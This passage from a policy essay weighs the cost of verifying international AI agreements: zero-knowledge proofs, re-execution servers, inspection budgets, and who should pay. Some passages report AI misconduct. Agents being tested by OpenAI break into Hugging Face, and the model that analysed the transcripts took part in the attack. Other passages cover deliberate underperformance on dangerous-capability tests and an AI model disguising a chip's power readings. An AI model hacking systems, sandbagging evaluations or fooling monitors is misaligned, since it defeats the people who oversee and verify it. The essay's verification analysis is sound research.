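An A100 could probably read 512 tokens with the 13-billion-parameter model in about a tenth of a second, so the proving multiple is roughly 1,000. That is much higher than FlashProve's 80, but it hardly matters when the computation is so small. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving each text would take 2.8 hours for a trillion-parameter model, and a test with 1,000 texts would cost about $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. The cost might be lower, because in the published figures a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long to prove.

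Interpreting a score is the harder problem. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is evidence about one stated measure and doesn't guarantee a model's safety or origin. A developer could train a model to do badly on questions about weapons, then restore the ability later with a little fine-tuning. Making the developer commit to a model before the auditor chooses the questions wouldn't prevent this, because the developer can guess the subject. A proof of a high score is therefore more informative than a proof of a low one, but an agreement to limit dangerous abilities would mostly need proofs of low scores.

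The score can also reveal secrets. An unusually low loss on a particular text suggests that the model memorised it, so a rival state acting as auditor could submit texts to find out what was in the training data. An agreement would have to limit which texts the auditor may submit, or how many.

Proofs could also settle disputes. Suppose a replay server repeats a training step and gets a different result from the declared one, and each side blames the other's equipment. If both machines fingerprinted their results after every operation, the two sides could find the first difference by repeatedly halving the range of operations to check. With about 2,600 matrix multiplications in a step, this would take 12 comparisons. The developer would then prove only the disputed operation, which would cost about $12 by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate.

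Their design would prove the exact arithmetic the chip performed, which matters because a proof about a whole-number version of the model couldn't settle a dispute over rounding. But the design couldn't show whether a wrong number came from cheating or a faulty chip.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe claims about training data, for example that a public classifier would flag less than 1% of it. The developer would prove the classifier's output on randomly chosen passages. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 15,000 passages are enough to be 95% confident that the flagged share of the dataset is at most one percentage point above that of the sample, however large the dataset is. If each proof took 50 seconds, like those for zkLLMPoT's smaller models, the proofs would cost about $420 in total. The developer could still disguise text so that the classifier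 missed it.

### When is secrecy worth the extra cost?

Re-execution could settle most of these claims too, so the case for proofs depends on what a leak would cost. Suppose that a computation costs x to run once, and that re-executing it has a probability p of leaking secrets worth L to the prover. If the proof leaks nothing and is equally reliable, it is the better choice when its extra cost is below the expected loss:

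(r − 1) × x < p × L

Suppose that L is $3 billion and p is 1%, both invented figures, so the expected loss is $30 million. If a proof costs 80 times as much as the computation it covers, it is worthwhile for any computation that costs less than about $380,000 to run. If it costs 500,000 times as much, the limit is $60. These limits give "narrow" a rough numerical meaning, and nearly everything in the examples above falls below the higher one. The limit rises as proofs get cheaper or the replay server becomes more likely to leak. With proofs at 80 times the cost, a facility that cut the chance of a leak to one in 100,000 would lower the limit to about $380.

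Chinese interest in proofs may also come partly from a concern for secrecy. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for small computations, and a state that wouldn't let a rival's auditors inspect its models might accept such proofs. Dong also wants independent tests before release and tamper-evident records afterwards.

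Other methods might protect secrets with less computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes verifying inference with privacy-preserving techniques because zero-knowledge proofs add so much computation. The proposal is meant for a customer who suspects a hosting company of substituting a weaker model. In a treaty, the suspect could be a state with a large budget for defeating the check, so the method would need testing against a much stronger opponent. If it passed, premise 2 would lose one of its best examples.

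### Can cheaper methods cover the rest?

Premise 3 has some support. Harack and colleagues conclude that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Verifying some of these agreements would require only existing hardware, while verifying others would require large investments in new infrastructure.

But "many agreements" doesn't mean all agreements. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* set thresholds that memory wipes or recomputation would have to meet, and no known prototype met them. If governments had a method that met one, the essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around it, assuming that AI systems weren't rapidly speeding up the research. Governments could use that year to improve the checks. On this view, cheaper methods only have to work until better ones arrive.

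Proofs often fall short in the same places as the cheaper methods. For example, neither can reveal an undeclared data centre. Proofs would help a great deal with declared training that is too secret to re-execute, but they aren't ready for that use. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful. If it is false, the agreement would have a gap, but that wouldn't be a reason to prove everything.

Another risk is that negotiators choose claims because they are easy to prove. Inference proofs are more advanced than training proofs, so an agreement built around software that already works would tend towards rules about inference. This is another reason to heed Lui's warning about relying on inference-only verification.

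### Proving a thin sample of everything

The main alternative to proving narrow claims is to prove a tiny random share of all declared work. The person who ran the informal test of Plan A's checks argued for doing this for inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a version for training, and describe the supposed impracticality of proofs as "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental".

The advantage of a thin random sample over a list of narrow claims is that nobody has to know in advance which claims will matter. A prover that learns the list can cheat on anything it doesn't cover, whereas under random sampling any declared computation might be checked. But a thin sample will probably miss a single decisive act, such as swapping in another model's weights between two steps. A proof about the finished model doesn't depend on choosing the right step, although it reveals the swap only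 if the swap changes the property being tested.

Proving several of the narrow claims costs a few hundred dollars or less, so a budget that covered them would leave almost everything for proving a thin sample of a run. Re-executing the sample is a stronger competitor for that money. Re-executing 1% of a billion-dollar run costs $10 million, while proving the same 1% costs $800 million even if proofs cost only 80 times as much as the original computation.

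### Leaving proofs out of the plan

A more sceptical view is that proofs cost too much for negotiators to plan on at all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute this view to recent governance analyses, which found proofs promising in principle but impractical at frontier scale, and they agree that this was true of earlier systems. One of those analyses, by Baker and colleagues, also warned that a proof could reveal the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to avoid this in their newer proposal by keeping the description of the training step private.

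For training, the sceptics are right for now, since even a working proof of concept is about three years away and an agreement signed next year would need checks that work by then. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if verification tools were closer to ready, which is a reason to fund proofs but not to rely on them.

Scepticism about proofs of inference is out of date, since FlashProve already works on a large model, though only for short replies. Negotiators could write the claim to be verified into the agreement without naming a method. The parties could then start with re-execution in a guarded facility and switch to proofs once both sides trusted the software.

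### Dividing $50 million

A 5% ceiling would allow up to $50 million to verify a training run that costs $1 billion. The split in this table is illustrative, and no agreement or developer has proposed it.

| Part of the budget | Amount | What it could buy | If costs are less favourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running overhead | $30 million | Reproducible, fingerprinted training at 3% overhead | Falls $70 million short at 10% overhead |
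| Re-execution | $10 million | 1% of the run, on matching chips | 0.1%, if repeating work costs ten times as much |
| Inspection | $5 million | About 330 inspector-days at $15,000 each | Fewer days, if the host's security costs come out of the same money |
| Proofs | $5 million | $62,500 worth of computation, at a multiple of 80 | $10 worth, at a multiple of 500,000 |

The multiple of 80 was measured for inference, and nobody knows whether training could reach it. If the run has 100,000 steps, each costs $10,000. The proof budget would then cover about six steps in the good case and a thousandth of one step in the bad case. If 1% of the steps were false, proving six at random would have a 6% chance of catching at least one. Re-execution would cover between 100 and 1,000 steps, which would raise that chance to between 63% and nearly 100%.

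The same $5 million buys many more proofs if they are kept for narrow claims. A million proofs of served replies would cost about $5,000 at FlashProve's price. A hundred tests of a trillion-parameter model, with 1,000 texts each, would cost about $560,000. The remaining $4.4 million could settle some 370,000 disputes over single operations, far more than any sensible agreement would produce. Chip time wouldn't limit these proofs. The harder part is finishing the software and paying each side's experts to examine it, so most of the $5 million might do more good there.

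The running overhead is the riskiest part of the split. At 5% instead of 3%, it would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for checking. The developer also has to incur it during training, whereas the parties can decide on many of the proofs afterwards.

### When should a failed check trigger a proof?

Asking for a proof only when work fails a cheaper check saves money if the check rarely misses violations, honest work rarely fails it, and the prover committed to its records beforehand.

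Re-execution of training steps could meet these conditions. If the verifier re-executes 1,000 steps and 5% fail for innocent reasons, proving one operation in each of those 50 steps would cost about $600, at $12 per operation. Checking all 50 steps in full would cost $700,000, at the $14,000 that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for a small full-step check. That still fits the budget.

Power readings would be a poor trigger for expensive proofs because they would raise too many false alarms. Kimpson's experiment implies roughly 11,000 an hour for 100,000 chips. Answering each one with a $12 proof would cost about $285 million over a three-month run, nearly six times the whole budget. The verifier would need to filter the alarms first, perhaps by comparing them with job records and re-executing the work that still looked suspicious.

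Some violations would never trigger a cheap alarm, so part of the proof budget should go to random checks that don't wait for one. A substituted model can write good replies, for example, so the verifier has to ask for proofs of served replies at random. A determined prover can also imitate normal readings. In one informal experiment, an AI model trained a small neural network while making the chip's power draw trace the outline of a reclining man. If the verifier asks for proofs only after an alarm, and the alarm catches half of all violations, even perfect proofs can't expose more than half of them.

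States may also hesitate to escalate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection of another member, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has used this power. A demand for proof might also seem like an accusation. Such demands would be easier to make if the agreement required them automatically after a set number of failed checks.

### How one weak link can undo the rest

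Adding a method makes cheating harder only if it offers another chance of catching the same violation. If two independent methods each catch a violation half the time, together they catch it 75% of the time. But if the verifier can detect a violation only when both methods work, the chance falls to 25%.

The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues depends heavily on links of this second kind. Its proofs show that sampled results match the developer's fingerprints, and the network taps show that the fingerprints describe real traffic. If a developer had a one in ten chance of defeating the taps and could then invent a consistent record of training that never happened, the system would miss that deception at least 10% of the time. Spending more on proofs wouldn't lower that rate, even if the proofs had an error rate of 10⁻²⁰. The researchers acknowledge that their trust model relies disproportionately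 on the taps, which still need open hardware that can keep up with the network and a reliable way to match traffic to calculations.

Narrow claims that are proved separately may also describe different models. Suppose a developer uses zkLLMPoT to prove a test score and FlashProve to prove which model is serving the public. Each system uses its own commitment to its own whole-number copy of the weights, so both proofs could be valid even if a harmless model took the test and a dangerous one answered users. To rule this out, the developer would also have to prove that both commitments came from the same original weights, or both systems would have to share one commitment.

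## Who would pay for verification compute in an AI agreement?

The earlier $50 million budget for verifying a billion-dollar training run consists of $30 million for running overhead, $10 million for re-execution, $5 million for inspection and $5 million for proofs. Anyone could pay for these, but some of the work can only happen on the developer's machines.

### Who has to do the work

Running overhead arises on the developer's chips during training. A government could reimburse the developer for it, but would first have to find out how much the extra steps slowed the run. Only the developer can measure this, and it has a reason to exaggerate. A developer that already trains reproducibly would also collect money for steps it takes anyway.

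The prover has to make a zero-knowledge proof itself, because doing so requires the model's weights, but anyone can pay for it. A false proof should fail the verifier's check no matter who paid, so the payer has little influence over the result, although it may decide how many proofs the prover makes.

Re-execution needs a separate server, which either side or both could own. Harack and colleagues suggest two data centres whose hardware both sides have checked, one in the prover's territory and the other presumably on neutral ground. Inspection and research require ordinary public spending on salaries, travel, equipment and grants.

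At least $35 million of the $50 million therefore pays for work on the developer's side. Even a well-funded international agency would directly control less than a third of the spending.

### The tokens that OpenAI gave METR

One investigation shows how much an inspector can depend on the company it inspects, even without taking a fee. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what the agents had done.

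According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. It needed the credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. METR says it could not have completed the inquiry in the time available without help from AI.

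The sum is 0.008% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A foundation or government could have paid it instead. But OpenAI also decided how fast METR could work, allowing it 40 million tokens a minute at first, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. An analysis that took one day at the final limit would have taken ten days at the first.

OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and supplied the transcripts. It shared about 285 transcripts at first, then a much larger set after METR pointed out gaps. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

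GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did much of the analysis, had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its work but wasn't confident it would have detected any.

Paying the $400,000 from a public fund would have solved very little of this. A treaty inspector in METR's position would need a right to the records, a guaranteed amount of compute, and preferably a model that the inspected company hadn't built.

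### When the developer pays

Charging the developer is simple, and it puts the cost on the activity that creates the need for checks. Proposals for domestic AI oversight in the United States often take this approach.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets these organizations accept payment from the company they assess at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report changes in funding that bear on their independence. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one. Earlier drafts let the state charge the organizations fees to recover its own costs (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), but the signed law has no such clause.

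The agency must also consider whether a verifier has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed". An evaluator that relied on a company's model and rate limits, as METR did, might struggle to meet that criterion even if it took no money.

Other proposals would make audits compulsory. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill passed by the Illinois legislature that would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A draft federal bill would require them to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The analysis also quotes an Anthropic proposal for government or pooled funding, which would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

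SB 813 bans result-based fees, but an auditor whose fee is fixed may still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again. Pooled funding addresses this problem. An international agreement could avoid it by letting the verifier choose the auditor while the developer pays.

That creates the opposite temptation, because a rival state could then request checks for free. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a small full-step check would cost $14,000, so 10,000 requests would cost the developer $140 million, nearly three times the budget in the example. The agreement would need a quota, as the missile treaties had for short-notice visits. It could treat refusing to pay for checks within the quota as a violation, just as it could treat refusing to answer a challenge.

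Fixed costs would again burden small developers most. For MiniMax, $10 million of inspection and expert review of proof software would have been more than twice the cost of a 3% running overhead on all its research compute. Baker and colleagues would exempt small projects, but a company just above their size threshold would still have to pay the full fixed cost unless someone else did.

### When the developer's government reimburses it

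Reimbursement protects small companies, but it weakens the developer's reason to keep costs down. A government could instead pay a standard rate, such as 3% of the cost of a covered run. On a billion-dollar run, the developer would receive $30 million. If its overhead were 5%, it would have to pay the remaining $20 million itself, and if it cut the overhead to 1%, it would keep $20 million. The government wouldn't need to measure the slowdown, but it would still have to agree with the developer on what the run cost.

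This money doesn't make the checks less independent, because the state and its developer are both already on the prover's side. But the other side might worry that a government could pay its favoured company far more than verification costs, and so subsidise the AI development that the agreement is meant to restrain. Publishing the rate would make such a subsidy easier to notice.

The public bill could also grow quickly. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold each year, a $30 million payment would grow with them to about $105 million after one year and $370 million after two. If a legislature refused to pay, the developer would bear the cost and might stop recording its work properly. The agreement should hold the state responsible for the records whether or not it reimburses the developer.

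### A common fund with an agreed scale

Members could instead pay into a fund that decides which checks to buy. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) compares 20 international organisations and estimates that an AI body that enforced standards would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million a year. Those organisations do little computing, so the range is probably too low for an agency that reruns AI work. Six replay servers of the size described earlier, each with 1% of a one-gigawatt data centre's compute, would alone cost almost $500 million a year.

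Curl argues that contributions should rise with what a member gains from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. The closest equivalent for AI is probably a charge based on compute. The usual alternative is to base contributions on national income.

Suppose the bill is $500 million a year. The compute shares below are Epoch AI's figures for chips delivered since 2022, used as a proxy for ownership. The income shares are assumed round numbers.

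| Payer | Share of compute | Bill by compute | Assumed share of income | Bill by income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | $360 million | 26% | $130 million |
| China | 10% | $50 million | 17% | $85 million |
| All other countries | 18% | $90 million | 57% | $285 million |

Dividing the bill by income instead of compute moves $195 million from countries with a lot of compute to countries that mostly have few chips to inspect. A state with 1% of world income and no AI data centres would pay $5 million a year, whereas it would pay nothing if the bill were divided by compute. It might accept this if it believed the agreement made a catastrophe less likely, but the IAEA's frozen budgets suggest that many such states would resist increases.

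Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only members of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, and the council would set the scale for their contributions. If those two paid the whole $500 million, the United States would pay $439 million and China $61 million on the compute scale, or $302 million and $198 million on the income scale. China would pay more than three times as much on the income scale, so the choice of scale would be a serious negotiating issue even though both sums are small compared with what either country spends on AI.

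Basing each state's share on its compute would give states another reason to hide chips, but a weak one. The whole $500 million is about 0.07% of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026, so a state would save very little by hiding a chip compared with the chip's price.

The larger danger is that a country paying a large share of the budget gains influence. If the two countries divided the bill by compute, the United States could remove 88% of the budget by withholding payment, and it also has the most data centres to inspect. That figure would fall to 60% if they divided the bill by income and to 50% if they split it equally. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either country could also block the budget, because the council adopts it by consensus.

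Curl recommends that mandatory contributions and the organisation's own revenue cover all its core work, so that it can survive if every voluntary donor leaves. The World Health Organization gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions, and some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. Penalties can make members pay. For example, the United Nations suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023 over unpaid contributions. But suspending one of two council members would probably end an AI agreement. Requiring each side to deposit a year's contribution in advance looks more practical, since inspectors could keep working while the governments argued.

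Audit fees could contribute only a little. Curl calculates that auditing about 45 leading AI companies at $200,000 each would raise roughly $10 million a year. METR used tokens worth twice that $200,000 fee on a single investigation.

The European Union already has a small, publicly funded system for expert advice on AI enforcement. The AI Act, its main law on AI, created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel's 60 members took up their posts in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission pays the experts it appoints to lead or contribute to tasks requested by the AI Office. Experts can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could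 affect their independence.

The panel may also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model without being asked, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the office requests, so experts would apparently do this work unpaid. An international agency could have the same weakness if its budget covered routine checks but not follow-up on unexpected suspicions.

### When the verifier pays for its own requests

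A state that pays for each check it requests has a reason to request only those it considers worth the money. The inspected state also can't hinder inspections by withholding funds. If the verifying state stops paying, it loses its own assurance that the other side is complying.

The EU uses a version of this rule too. National authorities can ask the panel's experts for help, and under the amended AI Act, as published by ai-act-law.eu, member states may have to pay them at the Commission's own rate. The original text, in SpringLex's *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* (2024), left the fees to later rules, which had to take into account the need for all member states to have effective access. A single rate is easier to administer but burdens Malta more than Germany.

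Small states could be unable to afford to join an AI agreement. Even rich states might buy too few checks, because a check by one state reassures the others for free. Suppose ten states would each pay $300,000 to learn the result of a check that costs $1 million. Together they value it at $3 million, but none of them would buy it alone. This free-riding matters less between two rivals that each want to know what the other is doing.

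The prover could also discourage requests by overcharging for proofs that only it can make. Fixed prices would prevent this, as they did for some flights under START, but the parties would have to revise them often because proofs are getting cheaper quickly.

A refund could help a state that suspects a violation but hesitates to pay for a check. If the check confirmed the violation, the prover would repay the cost. The refund should go to the state that requested the check and never to the laboratory that carried it out, because a laboratory that received refunds would profit from finding violations.

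| Who pays | Independence of the checks | Likely number of checks | Smaller firms and states | If the payer withholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Weak if it chooses the auditor | Too many if requests are free to a rival, too few if the developer decides | Fixed costs can ruin small firms | Treat as a refused check |
| Developer's state | Little changed | Still needs a quota | Protects firms in states that can afford it | The developer may stop keeping records |
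| Common fund | Strong unless one member dominates | Too few if members freeze the budget | Depends on the scale | Checks stop once reserves run out |
| Verifier | Strong | Too few where others benefit for free | Poor states can't afford to ask | The verifier loses its own assurance |

These arrangements can be combined. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at first and later return when the prover wants to change its equipment, when the verifier issues a challenge, and at random. The prover could reasonably pay for visits prompted by its equipment changes, and the verifier for its challenges. Random visits benefit everyone, so the common fund should cover them. A similar split would suit the computing. Developers could bear the running overhead and a fixed quota of proofs, the fund could pay for replay servers, and each state could pay for its requests beyond the quota.

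In the $50 million example, this would leave the developer with $35 million and the fund with $15 million.

### Who pays for the research

Much of the research on verification has come from AI developers such as Anthropic, start-ups such as Attestable, universities and non-profit groups. Governments have funded AI safety institutes. Curl gives budgets of £100 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one in 2024, but those sums covered far more than verification. Baker and colleagues name safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military's research agency, as possible funders of the remaining work.

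Companies tend to fund methods that customers will buy. A business may pay to know which model answered its question, but it has little reason to care how much compute a rival country used in training. Public funding would therefore make the most difference in proofs of training, secure network taps and the search for hidden chips. Public funding should also pay for people to test the tools by attacking them. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies and public contests could do this. Rival states would each want to fund their own attackers, since neither would put much trust in equipment that only the other had tested.

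### Who owns the replay server

Each of the replay servers described earlier would cost $81 million a year to own and run. The same money would buy about 40 million H100 chip-hours at $2 each, enough to run 4,600 chips all year. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, those chips would take four and a half days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

If every data centre gave 1% of its compute to replay, the replay servers would together have ten times as much compute as Plan A's optimistic estimate for unmonitored chips. Leaving them unmonitored would create a larger loophole than the one the agreement was meant to close. The servers need the same network taps and inspections as any other data centre, and both sides should have to approve the servers' software.

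Export rules could complicate ownership of the server. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to China, under controls that Baker and colleagues say cover more than a dozen countries, so China might be unable to buy a server that matched an American developer's machines. The developer could instead supply one chip in every hundred from each delivery, which would also keep the server matched after upgrades. Otherwise, if repeating work on different chips takes ten times as much computing, a developer that replaced its chips would cut the server's coverage to a tenth until the server's chips were replaced too. The verifier would have reason to distrust chips from the developer, so it would need a design like the one described earlier, which withholds the claimed answer from the chip.

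The owner would also be tempted to rent out idle time. A server that was idle half the time could earn about $40 million a year at the same hourly price, and an agency with a frozen budget might start to put paying customers ahead of checks. Using the spare hours for more random checks would avoid this and halve the number of false computations that a cheater could expect to get through.

Finally, the parties must decide what happens to the server if the agreement ends. The prover could easily seize a server in its own territory, along with any evidence on it. Putting the server on neutral ground makes seizure harder, but the prover then has to let its weights leave the country. Harack and colleagues describe a partial safeguard in which special hardware encrypts everything leaving a data centre with keys from both sides, so that neither can read the data alone. They also warn that no civilian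 AI data centre is currently believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. The agreement should therefore require the server to erase the weights after each check, so that it holds as little as possible if relations break down.
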